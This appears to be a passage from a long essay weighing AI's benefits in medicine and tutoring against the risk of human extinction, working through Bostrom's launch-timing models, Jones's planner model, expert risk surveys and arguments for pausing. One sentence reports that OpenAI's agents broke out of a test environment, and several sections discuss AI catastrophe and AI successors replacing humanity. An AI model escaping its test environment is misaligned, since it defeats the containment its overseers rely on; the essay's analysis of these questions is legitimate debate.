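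A person can count all of these deaths and still want to go slower. An existential catastrophe would kill the patients along with everyone else, so a delay that makes one less likely might save more lives than are lost by waiting. Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago and writes that he feels the urgency personally, but he still wants to slow down.

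### What AI has done for patients so far

Some of the best evidence that AI already helps patients comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In a randomized trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists used AI software to read mammograms in one group, while two radiologists read each mammogram without it in the other. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *The Lancet* that the radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% in the other group, with no more false alarms. That is about seven more early diagnoses for every hundred women with cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer (2026).

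These results measure detection, not deaths, and some of the extra cancers detected might never have harmed anyone. But hospitals could use such software now, and spreading this benefit doesn't require a more powerful general system, because the software only has to read mammograms.

The results for new drugs are thinner. As of October 2026, the FDA, the American drug regulator, had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In two large trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo. In another trial, of 606 adults, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate on an existing pill, deucravacitinib, according to chemXplore's *Takeda's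 zasocitinib outperforms deucravacitinib in Phase 3 psoriasis head-to-head* (2026). In its placebo-controlled trials, Takeda reports serious adverse events in 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib and under 1% on placebo. The FDA should decide whether to approve the drug in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

It is unclear how much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, targeted a known protein and used machine learning and physics simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds. The company's head of research says he would not call a compound identified in 2020 the "first AI-approved drug".

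AI played a clearer role in developing rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find both the protein the drug targets and the drug molecule itself. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 milliliters on the top dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. The result is encouraging, but few patients took the top dose. A year-long trial of about 320 patients began in China in September 2026, and its main results should come in late 2029.

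Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS, for example, got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

All these drugs began with older AI, because a molecule usually takes several years to get from computer design to its final trials. The clinical record in 2026 is therefore evidence about the AI of around 2020, and it can't show that today's systems are bad at finding drugs. It also shows how long patients wait after the computational work is finished.

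### Which steps AI can shorten

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000. AI seems to help most with Phase 1. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) reports a Phase 1 success rate of 80% to 90%, well above the historical average. The Phase 2 rate was about 40%, which is ordinary, though the sample was small.

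By the FDA's rough averages, which AIAIAI.FYI quotes, about 70% of drugs get through Phase 1, 33% through Phase 2 and 25% to 30% through Phase 3. The table applies these rates to 100 drugs, using the midpoint of 27.5% for Phase 3.

| | Pass Phase 1 | Pass Phase 2 | Pass Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rates | 70 | 23 | 6.4 |
| Phase 1 success rises to 85% | 85 | 28 | 7.7 |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 66% | 70 | 46 | 12.7 |

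AI that designs safer molecules would therefore add between one and two drugs per hundred, while AI that doubled the Phase 2 success rate would double the number of drugs. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, describes a paper he co-wrote in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that reached the same conclusion with a fuller model. The paper calls the evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Santoro (2026) agrees that AI has transformed the search for molecules, but says that was never the costly, failure-prone part of drug development.

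Daphne Koller, who runs the drug company insitro, explains the pattern by dividing drug development into three tasks. Scientists have to find what drives a disease, make a molecule that acts on it, and show that the molecule helps patients. AI has made the most visible progress on making molecules, but Koller thinks many of these molecules act on the wrong targets because nobody understands the underlying biology well enough. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it.

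AI also improves fastest where it gets quick, cheap and reliable feedback. A programmer knows within seconds whether code runs, and a laboratory can soon measure whether a molecule sticks to a protein. Researchers may need years to find out whether a drug slows dementia, because they have to wait for the disease to progress in people who don't get the drug, and more computing power doesn't shorten that wait.

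AI can reduce some of the waste in clinical trials by finding suitable patients, choosing hospitals and drafting documents for regulators. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor interviewed in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), fears that it will help only with statistics and paperwork, and not with the hard work of enrolling patients at hundreds of sites. Some companies are more ambitious and simulate a trial before they pay for a real one, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*.

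Amodei anticipated most of this in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. Very effective treatments get through trials and approval faster. By his account, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months and could arguably have done it in two months. If AI produced many treatments that good and companies tested them in parallel, a delay of about a year for each would still allow a medical revolution within a decade.

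This is persuasive for infections and for cancers that kill quickly, where a strong effect soon shows. It is much less persuasive for a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease in healthy fifty-year-olds, who would not fall ill for decades even without it. Amodei hopes that better laboratory models or simulations will reduce the need for human trials. Shaywitz, who used to work on early signals of this kind at the drug company Merck, points out that researchers must first establish that the early signal predicts what later happens to patients. For a slow disease, that may take years of the patient data they hoped to do without.

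How much a delay in AI would delay cures depends on what is holding up drug development. If companies already have more promising molecules than they can test, a year without better AI would mostly mean fewer molecules waiting for trials. If they have nothing that works, each month's delay in finding the right molecule also delays every later step by a month. Psoriasis looks like the first case, and Alzheimer's disease more like the second.

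Once a treatment passes its trials, factories have to make it and health services have to deliver it. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID vaccine. AI could plan production and deliveries better, but somebody still has to build the factory, pay for the doses and persuade people to accept them. Amodei is less confident about this stage than about the science. He writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest.

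### What students learn from an AI tutor

An AI tutor does not need FDA approval, so its benefits can spread much faster. A school can buy access in a day, but randomized trials have produced very different results on whether students learn more with these tutors.

The most favorable evidence on AI tutoring comes from a Harvard trial of 194 physics undergraduates in the fall of 2023. Shimabukuro (2025) describes a crossover design, in which every student took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in a class with experienced instructors. The researchers had written step-by-step solutions into the tutor's instructions so that it wouldn't invent wrong ones. *AI tutoring outperforms active learning* (Liang) reports a median test score of 4.5 out of 6 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class, with about twice the average gain for the AI lesson. This is an impressive result against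 good teaching, but the trial covered only two lessons, with tests straight afterwards, at one of the most selective universities in the world.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how well students performed after losing access to AI. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practiced mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had used only books and notes, a result that Machine Herald contrasts with Harvard's. Students who had received hints did about as well as the books-only group, so the more careful design avoided the harm, but the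 large gain in practice did not visibly carry over to the exam.

In Nigeria, a much poorer country, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school program in which secondary students practiced English with a GPT-4 chatbot under teachers' supervision. Their English scores ended up 0.23 standard deviations above those of students outside the program, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The comparison students got no extra lessons, so the trial shows that the program worked but not how much of the gain came from AI. The program also needed computers, an internet connection and teachers willing to stay late.

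Effects are smaller in studies with tighter comparisons. A GPT-4o tutor that chose practice problems to suit each student raised high-school test scores by 0.15 standard deviations, according to gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations*. The researchers equate this with six to nine months of schooling, though it is also equivalent to moving only from the 50th percentile to the 56th.

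In Britain, Google and the education company Eedi ran a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15, in which human tutors checked an AI's messages and edited them if necessary before sending. Students with AI-assisted tutors solved 66.2% of problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for students with human tutors alone. FutureEd counts the trial as one of two recent ones in which adding AI to live tutoring improved results. The trial was small and exploratory, and Eedi's *Launched* announces a follow-up with 1,525 students at ten schools.

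All of these students used the tutor, but *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading program in elementary schools where many children did not use it. The schools set aside time for the program, yet nearly half of the children who worked without a human helper never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Children who had an adult beside them to keep them engaged used it for one to four minutes more. A child who has a free AI tutor but nobody to encourage her may get almost nothing from it.

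### How much of this needs more powerful AI?

Very little of the educational benefit seems to depend on a stronger model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, helped students learn English in Nigeria but harmed learning in Turkey. The difference lay in how people designed and supervised the lessons. A more capable tutor might be better at noticing what a child has misunderstood or holding her attention, but schools could improve a great deal with the models they already have.

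Those models are also becoming much cheaper. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI tutoring that costs $100 per student today would cost less than $8 next year and about 60 cents the year after. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. Slowing frontier AI development might also slow the fall in costs, since much of the research that makes models better also makes them cheaper. But it would not reverse past price cuts, and cheaper models do not lower the cost of a laptop or a teacher's time.

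Much of AI's present benefit in medicine comes from specialized systems. The software in the Swedish trial reads mammograms. AlphaFold, which won its creators a Nobel Prize, predicts the shapes of proteins. Dubach describes a newer drug-design system from Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, that can identify a hidden protein binding site that experimentalists took 15 years to find. A government could restrict the training of more capable general models without restricting these systems, and could even move chips and researchers towards them. It would still have to watch some specialized systems closely, because one expert in viral genomes could help someone design a pandemic.

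Defenders of faster progress can reasonably reply that specialized systems do best where decades of data already exist, and that the hardest diseases are hard partly because such data are missing. Amodei's hopes rest on AI that, unlike a protein predictor, does a biologist's whole job, including inventing methods and deciding which experiments to run. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, and often make them late. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. Amodei thinks a large supply of brilliant researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

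Koller also expects AI to transform health eventually, but she thinks it will first need far more measurements of human biology, because nobody can work out the missing facts by reasoning alone. An AI biologist could plan and run those measurements, so she and Amodei disagree more about how long the work would take than about what AI could do. Stronger AI would speed up medicine enormously if progress is limited by a lack of insight, but having it a year earlier would help less if progress mostly has to wait for cells to grow and researchers to follow patients.

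Most of the 150,000 people who die each day die of causes that become more common with age, so the largest estimates of lives lost to delay assume that AI will help treat aging itself. Treating aging is the benefit that most plausibly needs AI far beyond today's, but it is also the most speculative. Without it, the estimated loss of life from a year's delay is considerably smaller. Any estimate that includes it should also account for the chance that treatment doesn't work or takes decades to prove.

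### Who loses when a cure comes late

If a cure arrives in 2037 instead of 2036, humanity keeps nearly all of its value, since people will go on using it for centuries. But someone who dies of the disease during that year loses the benefit completely. Amodei's father died in this way, before a cure for his disease arrived.

These deaths count for more under a person-affecting view than under an impersonal one. How they compare with the danger of extinction also depends on how large that danger is and how much a delay reduces it.

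A slowdown in frontier AI would mostly harm people who fall seriously ill in the 2030s and after, rather than the current patients whom the argument brings to mind. According to PharmaVoice, patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Many diagnosed this month will die before rentosertib's main results come in, and slowing frontier AI would make no difference to them because the drug is already in its final trial. Nobody yet knows who the future patients will be, but their deaths count just as much. A single company that abstains would delay their cures by much less than a slowdown of the whole field would.

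The case is different for people who die of diseases that doctors can already treat. A child who dies of malaria today needed a bed net or a cheap drug, and a faster AI race would have helped her only if it had led someone to deliver one.

In education, a delay is easier to make up. A seven-year-old whose school gets a good AI tutor ten years late will miss most of the benefit as a child, and that may affect her whole life, but she can still learn as an adult. Getting better tutoring a year sooner seems unlikely to justify much risk to anyone's life.

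### What cures would not fix

Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, objects to using medicine to justify building AI. She comes from biology and considers curing disease a noble mission. She observes that AI leaders who disagree about almost everything else now all answer a hostile public by saying that AI will cure cancer. She thinks they choose this answer because people still agree on how to value health but find it much harder to talk about dignity or purpose.

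Teslo thinks people fear that AI will make them unnecessary. In an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% said they worried about AI taking jobs, the most common fear in every state. In another poll, Americans greatly preferred new well-paid jobs to direct income support as a response to AI. Teslo concludes that work gives people status, belonging and some control over their lives, and that a cure for cancer would replace none of these. She would turn down the vague promise of cures if it meant "permanent deprecation of most humans' existence".

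The polls fit her explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that people don't trust the government to keep paying them. Amodei doubts that work matters so much for meaning. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and points out that people enjoy games and sports even when others are far better at them. That is a fair answer to worries about purpose, but it doesn't address worries about control, since a person can have close friends and absorbing hobbies and still have no say in how the world is run.

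Teslo deliberately leaves open whether AI will cure cancer and whether the cures would bring such a loss with them, so she gives no reason to think the medical benefit is small. She objects to the idea that this benefit could make up for a loss of another kind. Patients with cancer could reply that dying takes away their agency too, and that they would accept a good deal of uncertainty about the future of work to get a treatment. Healthy people who expect to live through the change might reasonably want to go slower.

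## Do the benefits justify the risk to humanity?

If humanity could decide collectively whether to build powerful AI, it would have no rivals, so premises (1) and (2) would not apply. It would only have to weigh the benefits in (3) against the chance of an existential catastrophe. Nobody is in that position, but someone who says that building powerful AI is good for the world, and not just that nobody can stop it, is claiming to know what humanity should choose.

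### How likely is a catastrophe?

The most widely quoted estimates of this risk come from a series of surveys of AI researchers. Alexander reports that in the 2024 survey, over half of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major conferences gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Most of the 1,580 were academics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous year's survey of 2,778 researchers. The median answer to one version of the question was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because some people gave much higher figures.

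Individual estimates vary more. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger's is above 10% within ten years. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also says at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 10% to 20% from Hinton, 10% to 25% from Amodei and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and now runs an AI company, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization.

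Nobody can check such numbers against past cases, because there are none. Hinton himself says that anyone who gives one is "really just making a wild guess". People reach their figures by judging how hard alignment is, how current models behave and how careful developers will be. Small changes in wording can also greatly change people's forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that two similar questions about when machines could do people's work produced median answers more than 69 years apart.

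The answers also depend on who is asked. Organizers of a Harvard event on AI risk put nearly the same extinction question to their audience, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how the survey of researchers framed its question, while the survey's lead author defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The surveys are decent evidence that many experts are worried, but poor evidence that the true risk is 5% rather than 20%.

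The estimates above also omit how quickly the chance of catastrophe would fall if humanity waited to launch powerful AI. To decide when to launch, humanity would need to know both that rate and the chance of catastrophe if it launched now, and the best date depends heavily on the rate.

The science writer Philip Ball thinks the numbers are a distraction. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by persuading the public that its engineers are geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. He is right that building AI doesn't make someone an authority on the fate of humanity. But the risk could be real even if talk of it suits the industry, and many of the worried researchers don't work for AI companies.

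Another skeptic, the computer scientist Cal Newport, doesn't believe in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), but he still objects to the race to build it. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he compares OpenAI's hacking tests to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a highway in the hope that one of them wins a navigation contest. If he is right about superintelligence, AI is much less likely to cause extinction, but also much less likely to cure every disease. A defender of building AI therefore can't combine the skeptics' low estimate of the risk with the believers' high estimate of the benefits.

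### Now or never

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a lot to spread the fear that AI could end humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) now argues that people alive today may have good reason to accept a large risk of that happening. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

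His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. If superintelligence cured aging, he assumes, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

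(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the inequality would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if those lives were also twice as good. The 97% figure therefore depends on AI curing aging, the most speculative of the medical benefits, and on everyone getting the cure.

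The argument also addresses a position few people hold, that superintelligence should never be built. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey want to slow or stop frontier development, but slowing development doesn't mean abandoning it. Bostrom points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban of unlimited duration, seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. Since launching later is also an option, showing that launching now is better than never launching isn't enough to justify launching now.

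### Now or later

Bostrom's next model allows for this. Safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Let *p* be the current risk, *r* the continuous rate at which it falls, *m₀* the yearly death rate before the launch and *m₁* the rate after a successful one. The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

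or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It balances two things. A further year of safety work makes the launch less likely to kill everyone, but some people die during that year who could have lived to see it. They should wait until the first effect is no larger than the second.

The table applies the formula with his death rates, 1/40 and 1/1,400.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk is now 10% | Wait if risk is now 50% | Wait if risk is now 80% |
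|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In this model, the wait should be longest when safety research works at a moderate speed. If research achieves little, there is no point in waiting for it, and if it works very fast, the problem is soon mostly solved. At a 10% risk, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by at least about 20% a year. Amodei believes an extra year or two could reduce the risk greatly, and if he is right, the model supports a slowdown of about that length.

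The model exaggerates the harm of waiting through a simplification: it gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population, because most people have most of their 40 years ahead of them. At that lower death rate, if safety improves by 5% a year, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to about 12% instead of 32%. This risk threshold would rise gradually as today's population grew older.

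The assumed death rate can determine whether it is better to launch now or wait. Suppose the risk is 10% now and five years of safety work would halve it. Launching now gives people an average of 1,260 years of life. Launching in five years gives them about 1,180 with the model's death rate, which favors launching now, but about 1,280 with the present death rate, which favors waiting. Never launching gives them 40. Both launch dates are so much better than never launching that comparing them with it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

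The best date also depends on who is choosing. If the risk falls 5% a year, then under the formula someone with 70 years left should wait until it reaches 21%, while someone with 10 years left should launch at 66%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry, so he thinks giving priority to the worst off would favor an earlier launch.

### Discounting and diminishing returns

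So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who care less about distant years, who expect life after superintelligence to be better, or who value each additional year less than the one before. The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, starting from a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
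|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 15 years | 23% |
| The same, and life is twice as good after the launch | 5.7 years | 37% |
| The same, with diminishing returns to extra years | about 9 years | 31% |

Discounting the future tends to favor delaying the launch of the AI, because it shrinks the value of living for centuries but barely reduces the harm of dying soon. But if life after the launch would be much better, discounting also gives people a reason to want it sooner. Diminishing returns to extra years of life make people more cautious, since they are less willing to risk the years they have left for a very long life.

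He models diminishing returns with a mild curve from health economics, in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. A person with these preferences would turn down a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, but would accept the bet if the chance of dying were just under 40%. I doubt that many people would accept it even then. In the now-or-never model, without discounting, the curve lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%.

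### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before anyone has built an AI capable enough to be worth launching, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once that AI exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it in their research. Bostrom expects a burst of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at yearly rates of 70%, 25%, 5% and finally 2%.

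This favors a short pause at the end. On the assumptions in the third row of the last table, when the risk is falling by 70% a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above about 3%. When the risk is falling by only 5% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is still above 37%. A group that started its pause with a 20% risk would therefore keep waiting while the risk fell fastest and end the pause soon after progress slowed. Under many sets of assumptions, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

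It can also be a reason to hurry beforehand, since as many people die during a year spent on weaker systems as during a year spent on the real one, and the year on weaker systems improves safety less. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice works only if somebody can stop at the right moment. Humanity could do that if it acted as one, but companies in a race might reach that point together, each afraid to be the last to launch. The advice also assumes that the system is safe to study before its launch, but OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July.

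Tests make the pause more useful. If researchers can learn how dangerous a system is, humanity can launch after good results and wait after bad ones, instead of fixing a date in advance. The paper's simulated tests are deliberately crude. They usually detect a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. That seems realistic, given METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Tests are useless if the people in charge have already decided to launch.

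### What the model leaves out

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. It covers only the interests of people alive now, and it assumes that someone can choose the launch date. He warns that in practice a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, move the work to less scrupulous countries or to the military, or become permanent. Like Hassabis, he worries that chips would keep improving during a pause. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because it would end when a competitor catches up, though he puts present leads at only a few months.

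These warnings apply to badly designed pauses, and a badly run race has its own dangers. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was shocked by the paper despite its disclaimers. In *Full speed ahead!*, he suspects that the disclaimers let its author deny recommending what readers will take from it. He also holds the author responsible for choosing to analyze the interests of existing people first and leaving the rest for later.

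Häggström mainly objects that the model counts years of well-being instead of what people want. He writes that an average person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would most likely be bewildered by the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent. A bewildered person hasn't thought the bargain over and refused it, and might come to like it if a trusted doctor offered it. Still, someone who claims to act in people's interests needs a good reason to ignore what those people say their interests are.

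Critics on an internet forum where the paper appeared pointed out that its model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a randomly chosen 97% of people, if the survivors live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest. Yet for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, the gamble is worse than the massacre, because the massacre leaves survivors who can have descendants. The philosopher replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance. Both points are fair, but the first means that the model, which seemed to permit a 97% risk, does little to justify one.

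Another critic suggested testing the case where people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the basic case, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, this fairly modest concern for posterity lengthens the best wait from about 9 years to 22 and halves the risk at launch, from 32% to 16%.

If effective treatments for aging were about to arrive without superintelligence, waiting to build it would lead to far fewer deaths than it would otherwise. Bostrom gives an example in which the rate of age-related decline falls by 90% within five years, making a 50-year wait no deadlier than a wait of less than 10 years today. He thinks such a breakthrough could come from specialized AI or ordinary medicine, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. If it is at all likely, a government that slowed general AI while funding research on aging would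 reduce both the danger from AI and the number of people who die waiting for it.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

AI builders promise prosperity as well as cures. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who must choose how long to run an AI that makes everyone richer each year but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction.

Let *c* be consumption per person, *u*(*c*) the value of a year of life at that level of consumption, and *u′*(*c*) the value of a little extra consumption. The AI makes consumption grow at a yearly rate *g* and has a yearly chance *δ* of killing everyone. Running it for another year raises the value of each later year by about *g* × *c* × *u′*(*c*), and puts *u*(*c*) at risk with probability *δ*. The planner should keep going as long as

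*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u′*(*c*)) < *g* / *δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them while they have more to lose by dying. So at some point, the planner should turn the AI off.

When a planner should stop using the AI depends mostly on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Suppose the AI adds 10% a year to consumption but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. The planner should stop once that ratio reaches ten.

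| If consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to | Run the AI for | Consumption is multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-half | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| one-quarter | 4.5 years | 1.6 | 4% |
| one-eighth | 2.4 years | 1.3 | 2% |

Economists use values throughout this range, so a reasonable disagreement about money can change the acceptable risk from 2% to 33%. In the middle row, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only one-sixth more valuable than it is today, so nobody with those preferences should accept more than a 14% risk for any amount of money.

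An AI that merely doubled people's remaining years of life, without making anyone richer, would justify a risk of extinction of up to 50% if each year counted equally. Bostrom notes that Jones similarly finds that a social planner can tolerate far more risk if the AI also lowers death rates. Economic growth alone is therefore a weak reason for people who are already comfortable to risk extinction. It is a better reason for very poor people, though richer countries could help them without new technology.

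### Small risks and repeated gambles

Häggström argues that even a tiny risk of extinction is not negligible. If AI has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. A company that expected an ordinary product to kill 8,000 people would struggle to get permission to sell it.

The same arithmetic can be used against delay when the risk is very small. A one-in-a-million risk of human extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and at Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, that many people die in about 68 minutes. If AI really would prevent most of the daily deaths, delaying it by a day to remove that risk would cause more deaths than it prevented. A 10% risk amounts to 800 million expected deaths, or almost 13 years of deaths from all causes at the current rate. If a ten-year delay could remove that risk, it would save lives on balance,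 even if the AI would have ended all death from the day of its launch.

In 2023, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of an existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%. By Häggström's method, a 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths in exchange for knowledge alone. Several company leaders say they are running far higher risks, although they expect cures as well as answers.

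A risk that is tolerable once may be intolerable when taken repeatedly. If humanity accepts a 2% risk for each new generation of AI, and the risks are independent, the total reaches 18% after ten generations and passes 50% at the thirty-fifth. To keep the total over ten generations at 2%, each generation could carry a risk of only about 0.2%. The risks may not be independent, since developers learn from each system they build, and a safe superintelligence might protect people from later ones. But the argument for accepting the risk has to include those claims. An industry that releases a stronger model every few months takes the risk repeatedly, unlike a patient who has a single operation for heart disease.

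### People who don't exist yet

An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future, which changes how bad both delay and extinction are. Extinction would remove the good future that a delay only postpones. If humanity could flourish for a million years, a one-year delay would lose about a millionth of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. In 2003, Bostrom used an argument of this kind to show that even very long delays could in theory be best if they made extinction less likely.

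Even on this view, waiting carries a risk, because something else could destroy humanity first. Suppose nuclear war, engineered diseases and all other non-AI threats add up to a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, an invented figure. If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, humanity should wait about 64 years and launch when the risk is just under 2%. Under the basic person-affecting model, the best wait for the same AI is about 9 years, when the risk is still about 32%. On both views, 50% is too dangerous and humanity should build the AI eventually, but people who are now middle-aged would not live through the longer wait.

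Few people hold a pure form of either view. Most care about their own lives, their families and, to some degree, whether humanity survives. In discussion with his critics, the philosopher said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it could be one part of a better view. He also observed, correctly, that governments spend much more on current citizens than on distant generations. But voters who neglect the far future have not agreed to risk human extinction.

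### Would AI successors count?

Matthew Barnett, who has worked on AI forecasting, argues that the impersonal view gives less support to delay than it seems. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave an empty planet, but an AI that replaced humanity might build a civilization of its own, with vast numbers of conscious beings whose lives were worth living. A strict utilitarian, who values everyone's well-being equally, has no basic reason to care whether those beings are human. Barnett therefore thinks the usual case for delay rests on an unstated preference for the human species.

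He still thinks extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but considering their interests means returning to the person-affecting calculation, which also counts the cures and longer lives they could gain. On that basis, he thinks faster development is the sensible personal choice for anyone who puts the risk below about 15%, though he grants that delay would be rational if the risk were very high.

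Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attacked this kind of reasoning in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the day after Coxon's resignation. He warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, praises the article as well informed and urges them to have an answer ready. One reader replied that a moral theory isn't false just because people dislike its conclusions, and gave the example of slave owners, who would have disliked being told that everyone's welfare counts equally.

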